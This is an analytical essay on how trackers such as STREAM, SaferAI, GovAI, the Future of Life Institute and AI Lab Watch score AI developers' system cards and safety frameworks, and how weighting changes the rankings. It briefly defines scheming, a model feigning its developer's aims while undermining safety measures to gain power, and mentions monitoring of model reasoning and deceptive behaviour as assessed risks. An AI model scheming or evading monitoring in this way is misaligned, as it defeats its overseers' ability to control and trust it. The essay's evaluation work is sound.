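Presence items are useful mainly because they leave relatively little to argue about. A rater can justify a point by quoting the passage that earned it, and a developer can challenge a zero by quoting a passage the rater missed. Specific wording also helps. McCaslin and colleagues preferred questions such as whether a card says that someone independently reviewed the answer key. They avoided vague ones such as whether it describes how a test was developed, because almost any sentence on the subject would satisfy them. Even with the detailed version of the criteria, Reed and colleagues found that they could not avoid some subjective judgment.

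Developers can also see from presence items what to do next. A company that gets a zero for failing to state the number of test runs can add the number, while a company that gets a C for its safety practices may not know how to earn a B.

Each item is quick to check, but a full set can still take a lot of work. Stanford scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which required 1,300 decisions, each made by two people, and the 2025 edition took a year. Much of that time went into designing the indicators, finding the information and corresponding with companies. STREAM requires less searching because the rater reads only one document, but the rater has to apply about 20 criteria to each test in it.

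The most obvious weakness of a checklist is that it can leave out the most important evidence. The Claude 4 card includes a controlled trial in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped people plan and acquire biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues themselves note that such trials can come closer to the real danger than a set of questions does. But the first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, so Reed and colleagues excluded the trial, and Anthropic got no credit for running or describing it.

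A card can also contain the right information and still leave readers with the wrong impression. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a reader would conclude that o3 was no better at solving problems in a virology laboratory. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio used that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

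Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the highest score the easier format could usefully measure. The format may not be the full explanation, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. Either way, the card did not show an improvement that a harder test revealed.

The o3 card states that the virology test was multiple choice with a single answer, so it would have earned the point for an item that only checked whether the format was reported. STREAM goes further and requires developers to explain any departure from the test designers' recommended method. OpenAI did this well for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions. But SecureBio published its recommendation for the virology test only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI had no published recommendation to refer to. A reader relying on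 the card alone would have had to know enough about such tests to suspect that two identical scores were a sign of a ceiling.

The test format also matters when someone adds a missing baseline. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the results in the Gemini card, which had compared the model only with other Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. Readers can judge the possible danger much better from this comparison than from the original chart. However, Reed and colleagues note under their chart that the experts took a harder format of the virology test than the model did. Including the experts' score would be enough to earn a card half a point on STREAM's criterion for human performance, but the card would have to disclose the difference in format to earn the full point.

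## Graded judgments of how good the content is

A yes-or-no item can show that OpenAI reported the format of its virology test, but not that the format was too easy to separate two models. Some graders try to capture differences like this by using a scale with several steps. SaferAI gives each company a percentage on each of 65 criteria. A 2024 proposal from GovAI uses letter grades from A to F for seven broader criteria, and the Future of Life Institute's experts give one letter grade for a whole domain, such as risk assessment.

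### SaferAI's seven levels

For each criterion, Stelling and colleagues choose one of seven levels. In shortened form, they word them like this:

| Score | How well the company addresses the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | "not mentioned at all" |
| 10% | "barely acknowledged with minimal reference", and almost no details |
| 25% | "partially addressed with limited information" |
| 50% | "moderately addressed with decent information", but important gaps remain |
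| 75% | "well addressed with substantial detail", with minor gaps |
| 90% | "addressed excellently with comprehensive detail"; implementation appears complete, robust and mature |
| 100% | "fulfilled to the highest possible standard"; implementation is exemplary |

The steps are smaller at the two ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues think distinguishing nothing from almost nothing takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers. SaferAI's first ratings graded companies out of 5. According to *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, a company needed more than 4 for its risk management to count as strong, and all of them scored far below that.

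Each criterion also has a checklist. One criterion is that the company defines, at least in words, its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it is willing to accept. To satisfy the checklist, the company has to state this limit clearly for every kind of risk it covers, though it can use the same limit for all of them. The limit could be a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, but a description of a scenario is enough.

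Three companies' scores on this criterion show how the levels work in practice:

- Meta scored 75%. For each kind of risk, it describes catastrophic outcomes that it must try to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.
- xAI scored 50%. It gives a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but has no tolerance for loss of control over its models.
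- Google DeepMind scored 10%. It refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and it explicitly sets no limit for misalignment.

The scale lets a rater give xAI's answer partial credit, whereas a yes-or-no item would have forced a choice between complete and missing. xAI lost marks for the risk it left out. The checklist does not cover whether 100 deaths is a sensible limit.

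A company also scores lower for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it "will". Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework should settle in advance what a company will do, so that regulators and the public can examine the plan before a danger arises. They make an exception for some criteria, where a company can earn credit by letting outside auditors check what it does. They ranked Google DeepMind just below Meta partly because it made heavier use of phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

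The rule still leaves the rater a lot of discretion. On the criterion for halting development when safeguards fall short, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at its highest capability level, but does not address withdrawing a released model. xAI writes only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Both scored 50%, so a reader who sees only the number can't tell a firm promise with a gap from a heavily hedged one.

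There is also a case for writing "may". Stelling and colleagues accept that keeping some discretion can be pragmatic while the technology is so uncertain. A company that writes "will" to get a better score may drop the promise later. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line.

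### SaferAI's results

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and no company scored above 50% in any of the rubric's four parts.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. (The study's abstract gives 51%. The difference seems to come from the part on analysing risk, where the lower total uses the best single company's 28% instead of the combined 39%.) This is evidence that companies could score much higher using only commitments that at least one competitor has already written down. Whether this would make them safer depends on whether better frameworks reduce risk, which Stelling and colleagues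 explicitly assume.

Even this imaginary company would earn only about half marks. SaferAI's criteria come from industries that have had decades to develop their risk management, and Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it has done a third of what a reasonable regulator would require today.

The reasons behind the scores are more useful to a developer than the totals. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues publish the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, over 100,000 words in all. Anyone who thinks a 25% should have been a 50% can check the evidence and dispute the score.

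According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, so the ratings on its website may differ from the figures here. These figures come from the study and describe frameworks published before February 2026.

### GovAI's letter grades

Where SaferAI divides a framework into 65 parts, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed judging it on seven broad qualities:

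| Criterion | What the grader has to judge |
|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? |
| Robustness | Would it still work if the risks changed or some of the tests and safeguards failed? |
| Feasibility | Can the company do what it has promised? |
| Compliance | Are its staff likely to carry out the commitments? |
| Empowerment | Do those staff have the resources and independence they need? |
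| Transparency | Is the framework clear and complete enough for outsiders to examine? |
| External scrutiny | Do independent experts review the framework and audit how the company applies it? |

Alaga and colleagues break these down into 21 indicators. The three for credibility are a clear explanation of how the framework would reduce risk, empirical evidence for that explanation, and agreement among relevant experts. Alaga and colleagues regard expert agreement as weaker than empirical evidence because experts can be biased.

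Graders give a framework a letter grade on each criterion. An A means the framework fully satisfies the criterion, any further improvement would be marginal, and the company's effort is clearly in proportion to the stakes. An F means the framework completely fails the criterion, almost every part needs work, and the effort is far from sufficient.

The credibility criterion measures adequacy directly. Alaga and colleagues point out that it does not depend on current best practice, so a company could follow every existing recommendation and still get a poor grade if those recommendations would not keep people safe. The company could not lose marks for this on a checklist drawn from best practice.

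Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to produce the grades. The simplest is a survey, preferably of more than 20 independent experts. In a Delphi study, the experts also see a summary of one another's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and can then change their grades. In an audit, graders can read confidential material and interview staff. They expect this access to help most with four of the seven criteria, namely credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. A survey of experts who have read only the public framework would presumably be least reliable on those four.

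Alaga and colleagues list six weaknesses of their own rubric:

1. It contains no model commitments, so a company with a poor grade learns what to improve but not how.
2. Qualities such as robustness are abstract and hard to measure, and different graders may reach different results.
3. Only people with expertise in AI safety and governance can apply some of the criteria, and there are few of them.
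4. The list of criteria is probably incomplete.
5. Graders may struggle to tell neighbouring letters apart, especially in the middle of the scale.
6. The criteria all count equally, although a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise for five As elsewhere.

The last problem is one reason they advise against a single overall grade. SaferAI's approach addresses the first two best, because a company can act on a specific missing commitment and a rater can check for it. Stelling and colleagues describe the GovAI rubric as a proposal that its creators had not applied to any framework, so its practical value is still unknown.

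### One letter for a whole domain

Of the three approaches, the Future of Life Institute's relies most on the grader's judgment. Its grading sheets contain evidence about each company and explanations of what every indicator covers and why it matters. The institute also provides legal background, such as the relevant parts of the EU's Code of Practice, American state laws and Chinese regulations. It tells the expert graders to treat this as context, not as a pass mark.

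An expert grading a company's risk assessment reads information on six indicators: its tests for dangerous capabilities, its elicitation methods, any controlled trials of how much its models help people cause harm, independent review of its tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. The expert then gives the company one letter grade for all six. The grading sheets describe the performance each grade requires, so in principle every company could get an A or every company could fail. The experts grade only the domains they know well.

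In July 2026 the panel gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ each for risk assessment and Meta a D+. The institute attributes OpenAI's narrow lead to its broader set of tests and its work with a range of outside testers. It publishes the panel's average grades but keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether all seven experts agreed on a C+ or some gave a B and others a D.

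The panel can give an opinion on whether a company's whole approach makes sense. Several companies plan to control advanced models partly by studying their inner workings or monitoring their written reasoning. The panel doubted this strategy, and one comment was that "detection is not prevention." A company could document its monitoring perfectly and still get a low grade from an expert who holds that view. Other experts would disagree, and a different panel might grade the same evidence more generously.

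The panel also graded safety frameworks, using SaferAI's set of indicators. Anthropic got a B-, and Google DeepMind's C was slightly better than Meta's C-, the reverse of their order at SaferAI. Newer frameworks may explain some of the difference between the two sets of results, since the panel looked at evidence up to June 2026. But by ordinary school standards, 34% would probably be a failing mark and a B- a fairly good one. Neither tracker grades on a curve, but SaferAI's top marks evidently require something much further from current practice than the panel's do.

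### Criticism without a scale

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who was still running AI Lab Watch, started a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis. It covers companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, as he explained in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. He examines in prose whether a company's published results support its conclusions, such as that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon.

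According to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), the companies usually failed to explain why their results indicated safety. For example, OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Yet o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests in its system card, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI considered that test nearly saturated. OpenAI did not say how it reached its conclusion or what result would have changed it.

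The other companies' reasoning was also hard to follow. Google DeepMind relied on open-ended testing, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently help with the hardest stages of making a weapon. But the company published results only from six multiple-choice tests. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4 without explaining what most of them meant or which tests its conclusion depended on.

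Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimated their models because they had not tried hard enough to get the models to perform at their best. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills. When it later counted several attempts at each task instead of one, the score rose to about 0.72. Meta had concluded from low scores on a set of cybersecurity tests that language models were not yet much of a threat. Other researchers then let the models use tools and reason step by step, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%.

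Within months, as Stein-Perlman describes in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had begun to say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that safeguards made them safe to release. He therefore had to examine the evidence for those safeguards. He found that Anthropic and OpenAI had given decent evidence that their filters for harmful answers were robust, though not a complete argument, while Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards. Stein-Perlman could follow the change in claims by writing another post, whereas SaferAI or Stanford would have had to write new criteria.

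Prose is harder to compare or track over time. Stein-Perlman calls some of his examples cherry-picked and says public information about elicitation is too limited for a systematic analysis. He also admits that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed with him about whether to count only a model's first attempt at a coding task. By that point he had added a small scorecard to the site. The Future of Life Institute lists the site's last update as 1 September 2025, so the site's criticisms concern models that developers have since replaced.

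### Do degrees measure adequacy?

Stelling and colleagues assess only whether commitments are present, not whether they are adequate, even though SaferAI's scale uses words that describe quality, such as "robust", "mature" and "exemplary". They give examples of what this misses. A company could define its danger thresholds clearly but set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could also promise an outside audit and then choose auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems. In both cases, the company would score well on the relevant criteria.

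The scores on individual criteria mostly fit this description. Anthropic got 100% for how often it would test its models because it specified both a fixed interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests. The South Korean company Naver got 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Stelling and colleagues gave these scores for precise schedules. Their reasons do not address whether three months is short enough.

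Elicitation is a harder case. OpenAI scored 90% and Anthropic 75% on whether their frameworks justify the claim that their testers try as hard as a real attacker would. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI with describing several methods with nuance and expertise, which is a judgment about the quality of the description rather than of the testing. Stein-Perlman found that both companies gave their models only one attempt at AI research tasks, although a real user could try several times and keep the best answer. He also noted that Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on part of a research test, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the previous model. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman had not worked out how much of the gap this explained. Even so, the high elicitation scores would not have alerted a reader to the problem.

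SaferAI's percentages seem best treated as a measure of how specific, thorough and firm a company's commitments are. This goes beyond checking whether commitments are present, but it doesn't establish whether they are adequate. The measure is still useful because nobody can judge the adequacy of a vague commitment. Stelling and colleagues go further and expect frameworks that do well on their 65 criteria to also do well on broader rubrics like GovAI's. That may be true for transparency but is doubtful for credibility, since a framework with precise but badly chosen thresholds could score highly at SaferAI and deserve a low grade from GovAI's experts.

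To judge adequacy, a rater needs to know several things that a system card may not contain. The most basic is why the test supports the conclusion. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, uses the example of a model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A high score does not by itself establish expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability. A developer can make the opposite mistake with dangerous capabilities, by inferring from a low score on one narrow test that its model could not help with a much broader task.

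A rater also has to know how hard the testers tried, what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, and who did the testing. Reed and colleagues found gaps on the first two points in all three cards they examined. On the third, *Audit Cards* (2025) reports that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had to the model. A card could use the same sentence to describe ten days of testing by experienced virologists with full access and two days of testing by a contractor the developer regularly hires.

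Even with a complete card, the rater would have to judge whether the test was any good, which takes knowledge of the subject. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an earlier list of good practices for such tests, leaves out this judgment, and its writer admits to not having worked out which tests are good. The writer also remarks that "One good eval is better than lots of bad evals", whereas a rubric that rewards a developer for each additional test would encourage running more tests even if they were bad.

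Some of the necessary evidence is not public. Stelling and colleagues say that judging the quality of a company's processes would require internal documents and data on whether its safeguards work. GovAI's proposed auditors would have that kind of access, and METR had some of it when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. A rater with only the public document can make a narrower judgment about whether the developer's conclusion follows if everything it reports is true. Stein-Perlman made this kind of judgment when he criticized the o3 card, and he didn't need private information to do so.

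### One passage, four scores

Suppose a developer includes this invented passage in a system card:

> The model correctly answered 61% of 120 questions about practical problems in growing viruses. Twelve virologists with doctorates averaged 48% on the same questions. The model had one attempt at each question and no internet access. We conclude that it would not meaningfully help an untrained person make a biological weapon. We may repeat the test on later versions.

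The table shows how a rater might score the comparison between the model and the virologists, but no tracker has graded this passage. SaferAI wrote its scale for frameworks and has no criterion for human baselines, so the third row uses only the wording of its levels. The letter grade in the last row covers only this passage, whereas the Future of Life Institute's experts would grade a whole domain.

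| Method | What the rater decides | Illustrative score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no item | Does the developer report how people did on the test? | 1 out of 1 | The experts' average is there |
| STREAM's three levels | Does it describe those people in enough detail? | ½ out of 1 | It gives their number and qualifications, but not how it recruited them |
| SaferAI's seven levels | How thoroughly does it cover the comparison? | 50% | The information is decent, but recruitment and the spread of the experts' scores are missing |
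| Letter grade | Does the comparison support the conclusion? | D | The model beat the experts, and the developer does not explain why it would be little help to a novice |

The passage gets full marks on the easiest question but a poor grade on the hardest. If the developer adds two sentences about how it recruited the virologists and how much their scores varied, the STREAM score could rise to 1 and the SaferAI score to 75%. The letter grade should stay at D, because describing the experts better doesn't explain why a model that outperforms them is safe.

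Changing the last sentence to "We will repeat the test every three months" would not affect any score in the table. But the same promise in a framework might raise the developer from 10% to 90% on SaferAI's separate criterion for how often a company tests its models. Naver earned close to 90% for a similar promise.

Suppose the developer keeps those sentences and adds the results of a controlled trial. Sixty people without laboratory training tried to plan a difficult procedure, half of them with the model and half with only a search engine, and the two groups did equally well. The first three scores would stay the same because the trial adds no information about the virologists. The letter grade might rise to a B because the developer has given a reason to believe its conclusion. An expert might still not give an A until the developer says how long the participants had and whether the model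 they used would refuse to answer questions about viruses.

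## Weighting sections and combining scores

After scoring the criteria, most graders combine the scores with a weighted average:

Total = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each s is the score on one criterion or section, and each w is its weight. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so weights of 1, 1 and 2 give the same total as 25%, 25% and 50%.

Giving every criterion the same weight is a judgment that they all matter equally. The number of criteria on a subject then determines how much that subject counts. Only five of the 100 indicators in Stanford's index are about risks, so those disclosures can change a company's total by at most 5 points. If the team split one of the five into two questions, that indicator's subject would count twice as much, even though nobody had decided it was twice as important.

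Statisticians have studied how to weight other composite indicators, which combine many measures into one number, such as a score for a country's competitiveness. According to *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* (2019), most of these indicators use equal weights, but there is no consensus on the best method. In *An Assessment of Weighting Methodologies for Composite Indicators*, Sharpe and Andrews (2012) write that every weighting scheme has shortcomings. They describe an index of economic well-being that switched to equal weights after critics said it was biased against sustainability.

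### Four ways to set the weights

Zach Stein-Perlman set the weights for AI Lab Watch according to how important he thought each category currently was for safety and how much information its criteria captured. He weighted the criteria within each category in the same way. These were the weights and the three highest-scoring companies' results in July 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
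|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| **Weighted total** | **100%** | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** |

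Scheming means that a model pretends to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman gave it almost twice the weight of misuse, and someone who worries more about biological weapons might swap the two weights. That would change each company's total by less than one point, because all of them scored 12% or less in both categories. A heavily weighted category has little effect on a ranking if every company does badly in it. Equal weights for all seven categories would also leave these three companies in the same order, with about 26%, 20% and 15%.

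The ranking depends on which categories a reader cares about. OpenAI scored higher than Google DeepMind on both risk assessment and sharing information, the two categories closest to the content of a safety report. Google DeepMind came second overall mainly because of its safety research.

Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the weights were largely judgment calls. When he announced the scorecard, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site displayed so many numbers if its creator did not feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and conveyed a lot of real information, and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. Another reader, Anders Lindström, called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean,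 but nobody in the discussion answered him.

A company could score 37% on AI Lab Watch through many different combinations of research, testing and security, so the score is harder to interpret than 37% on a test with 100 equally difficult questions. It is mainly useful for comparing companies according to one person's priorities.

SaferAI uses both equal and unequal weights. Stelling and colleagues give each of the four parts of their rubric, which they call dimensions, 25% of the total. Within each dimension, they weight the criteria by their importance for managing risk. The weights are nested, so finding out how much one criterion counts means multiplying several percentages. The Future of Life Institute reproduced SaferAI's weights in July 2025 in three documents, including the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The other two are the Future of Life Institute's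 *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The weights in SaferAI's later study may differ in detail. Multiplying the July 2025 weights gives these shares:

| Criterion | Calculation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The company involves external auditors | 25% × 20% × 50% | 2.5% |
| Its own staff have an adequate method for finding unknown risks | 25% × 20% × 70% × 70% | 2.5% |
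| It defines its risk tolerance, at least in words | 25% × 35% × 80% × ⅓ | 2.3% |
| It has an executive risk officer with enough resources | 25% × 20% × ⅙ | 0.8% |
| It reports publicly what its risks are | 25% × 5% × ⅓ | 0.4% |

Involving external auditors counts six times as much as reporting risks to the public. Equal weighting would give each of the 65 criteria about 1.5% of the total. The heavier weight on auditors is reasonable for a rubric about risk management, but it makes the total a poor guide to how much a company discloses.

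The Future of Life Institute lets its experts choose their own weights for the indicators when they give each domain a letter grade. It converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, then averages the experts' grades for each domain and averages the six domains equally. In July 2026 this gave Anthropic 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28. A B- normally starts at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, and the institute seems to round down when it converts the averages back to letters, so OpenAI got a C.

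An expert can weigh each piece of evidence in light of the rest, which fixed weights don't allow. For example, an expert might give little credit for a programme that pays outsiders to find vulnerabilities if the company has not tested for dangerous capabilities at all. But readers can't check how much weight the expert gave to either fact. The institute acknowledges a tension between this discretion and consistency across experts and domains.

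Weighting the domains equally can also give individual indicators unequal weight. The domain on safety frameworks has four indicators and the one on information sharing has ten. If an expert weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each indicator on safety frameworks would account for 4.2% of the overall grade and each one on information sharing for 1.7%.

Mamirov and colleagues fixed all their weights for the AI Transparency Atlas in advance. They weighted the sections unequally because they thought weighting every field equally would hide the gaps that matter most to regulators and the public. Safety evaluation received 25% and critical risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, 20%. Model details and training data received 15% each, intended use 10%, inputs and outputs 6%, and hardware, software and energy use together 5%. Risk mitigations, the measures a developer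 takes to reduce the dangers, received 4%.

Information about safeguards is worth only 4 points, the same as information about the model's architecture. This is hard to defend for frontier models, since several developers now rely on safeguards to argue that their models are safe to release. Red-teaming results are worth 1 point, the same as naming the organization that developed the model.

Mamirov and colleagues also say that their weights revealed serious gaps that were invisible under unweighted scoring. Across the 50 models they scored, the largest losses were 148 points for deceptive behaviour, 124 for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 116 for child safety. Each of these topics is worth 4 points per model, or 200 points in all, so the models lost between 58% and 74% of the available points. These gaps are real, but ranking them by lost points partly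 reflects the weights that the graders chose. Red-teaming results, for example, are worth only 1 point per model, so they could never have appeared near the top of the list. Even if they had been missing for all 50 models, the loss would have been only 50 points.

### Recalculating SaferAI's ranking

SaferAI's published scores show how much a ranking can depend on the weights. The first five columns below come from Stelling and colleagues, except for the extra decimal place in the total. The last two columns were recalculated from their figures and are not SaferAI's results.

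| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Total, equal weights | Risk treatment counted twice | Governance left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34.3 | 35.6 | 29.3 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 32.7 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24.3 | 24.2 | 19.7 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21.3 | 21.0 | 23.3 |
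| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 20.3 | 21.6 | 23.3 |

With equal weights, Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind. Risk treatment covers the measures a company takes to reduce risk, and someone could reasonably argue that it matters more than the other dimensions. Counting it twice puts Google DeepMind ahead by 0.6 points:

- Meta: (23 + 27 + 2 × 20 + 15) ÷ 5 = 21.0
- Google DeepMind: (22 + 21 + 2 × 27 + 11) ÷ 5 = 21.6

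The published scores are rounded to whole percentages, which could explain a gap this small. But if risk treatment counts three times, the gap grows to 1.7 points, which rounding cannot explain.

First place also depends on the weights. Anthropic leads because of its 49% for governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who audits them. Without that dimension, OpenAI would lead by more than three points and G42 would fall from third place to fifth. OpenAI would also lead if governance's weight fell from 25% to below about 19%, with the rest divided equally among the other three dimensions.

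This doesn't mean that SaferAI chose the wrong weights. Someone who thinks good decisions depend on independent oversight has a reason to keep governance at 25% or even raise it. Leaving governance out also changes the order of only four of the 66 possible pairs among the 12 companies. But one of those pairs is the top two, the part of the ranking readers are most likely to remember.

### When a strong section hides a weak one

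In a weighted average, a high score in one section can make up for a low score in another, which statisticians call compensation. *Ratings and rankings* (2011), a statistical study of composite indicators, notes that critics object to linear totals, such as weighted averages, for this reason. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) explains that a country with uneven scores can get as high a total as one with balanced scores.

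The same can happen to AI companies. SaferAI gave xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA the same total score, 16%. NVIDIA scored between 11% and 23% in every dimension, while xAI scored 22% on risk identification but only 5% on risk treatment. A reader who saw only the totals would not know that xAI's framework contains almost nothing on reducing the risks it identifies.

For some criteria, Stelling and colleagues deliberately let a high score make up for a low one by taking the higher of the two, because a company can reach the same goal in different ways. For example, a company that does not commit to robust testing of its own can still earn full marks if outsiders do robust testing for it. This makes sense when one practice can replace the other, but less sense across whole dimensions, since a good audit committee does not replace a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon.

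One alternative is to change the formula. The 2026 review gives a general version in which the grader raises each score to a power, p, takes the weighted average and then takes the pth root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for four equally weighted scores is the fourth root of their product. As p becomes more and more negative, the result approaches the lowest score. *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) names the geometric mean and the minimum as ways to penalize imbalance. Applying them to SaferAI's scores gives these recalculated totals:

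| Company | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Lowest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.3 | 32.4 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 33.3 | 33.0 | 28 |
| xAI | 16.0 | 13.9 | 5 |
| NVIDIA | 15.5 | 14.9 | 11 |

With a geometric mean, OpenAI moves slightly ahead of Anthropic, and NVIDIA ahead of xAI, even though the weights are still equal. A geometric mean also gives companies more reason to work on their weakest areas. If xAI raised its score for risk treatment from 5% to 10%, its ordinary average would rise by 1.25 points and its geometric mean by 2.6. Raising risk identification from 22% to 27% would add the same 1.25 points to the ordinary average but only 0.7 to the geometric mean.

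However, a geometric mean still lets high scores offset low ones, although the high scores must be higher than with an arithmetic mean. It is also zero if any score is zero, which would make it useless for combining SaferAI's individual criteria, since companies score 0% on many of them.

A cap set by the weakest section is stricter and easier to explain. If the Future of Life Institute capped each company's overall grade at its lowest domain grade, Anthropic would drop from C+ to D+ because of its grade for existential safety, the domain on preparing for extreme risks from future AI. OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. A high grade for information sharing could then not offset a low one for existential safety, but Meta would get the same grade as Mistral, which did worse in every domain except the one they both failed.

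Graders can also require certain items. The most demanding version is STREAM's strict reading, in which a card has to satisfy every applicable criterion. *Measuring What Matters* proposes a softer version for an index of how far the people affected by AI can influence it, which has four equally weighted sections. For buyers and safety-critical uses, the paper recommends minimums for the overall score, each section's score and the amount of available evidence. The section minimums prevent a developer from passing by doing very well in three sections and ignoring the fourth. The paper also recommends that buyers check that the developer publishes a few basic documents, including a current model card and a policy for handling vulnerability reports.

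The last option is to subtract points for serious omissions. OWASP, a software security organization, does this in a tool that scores AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable inventories of a model's data, licence and other components. The tool awards up to 100 points in five categories. An inventory missing one critical field loses nothing extra, but one missing two or three loses 10% of its score, and one missing four or more loses 20%. A score of 80 would drop to 72 or 64. An inventory missing five or more fields from a second group, classed as important, loses another 5%.

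These penalties lower the average score only slightly. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used the tool on 97,940 models from Hugging Face and found an average score of 54.3. Every inventory earned all 20 points for required fields, such as the file's serial number. Model-card content, such as datasets, limitations and safety risks, is worth 30 points, but the average inventory earned only 19.5% of them. The category averages add up to about 57 points, so the penalties removed fewer than 3 points on average. A reader would probably not guess from a score of 54 that four-fifths of the model-card content was missing.

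For a safety report, a short list of required items seems better than a penalty or a different kind of average. If a report fails because it doesn't state which version of the model the developer tested, the developer knows what to add and the reader knows what is missing. Neither could learn this from a lower score alone. The list has to stay short, though, because nearly every report would fail a long one.

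### Items that do not apply

Some criteria don't apply to every report. Raters usually leave these out of both the numerator and the denominator, which makes the remaining criteria count for more. The invented card that scored 30% earlier earned 1, ½ and 0 on criteria with weights of 20%, 20% and 60%. If the rater decides that the third criterion doesn't apply, the total becomes (20% + 10%) ÷ 40%, or 75%. Because this decision alone can change a card's score so much, a rubric needs clear rules about when a rater may leave out a criterion.

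Leaving items out can also penalize a developer for doing more. STREAM has three criteria for a comparison with human performance and two for tests without one. Suppose a card about a multiple-choice test fully satisfies eight of the 17 other criteria. If the developer made no comparison and fully explained why, the card would satisfy 10 of 19 criteria, or 53%. If the developer made a comparison but described it too briefly to earn any credit, the card would satisfy 8 of 20, or 40%. Readers might still learn more about the danger from the second card. A grader who turns the counts into percentages should publish the counts as well.

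An item that doesn't apply is different from one for which the grader found no evidence, although a careless rater might leave both out. Mushkani calculates three scores to deal with missing evidence. Suppose a section has ten indicators, and the grader can find evidence for only four of them, which earn 2 points in total:

| What happens to the six unknown indicators | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
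| They count as 0 | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |
| The grader leaves them out | 2 ÷ 4 | 50% |
| They count as 1 | (2 + 6) ÷ 10 | 80% |

Mushkani publishes each score as a range, along with the share of indicators that had evidence. In the first results, OpenAI led with 32% when unknown indicators were left out, but only about 40% of its indicators had evidence. Anthropic scored 20%, and about 28% of its indicators had evidence.

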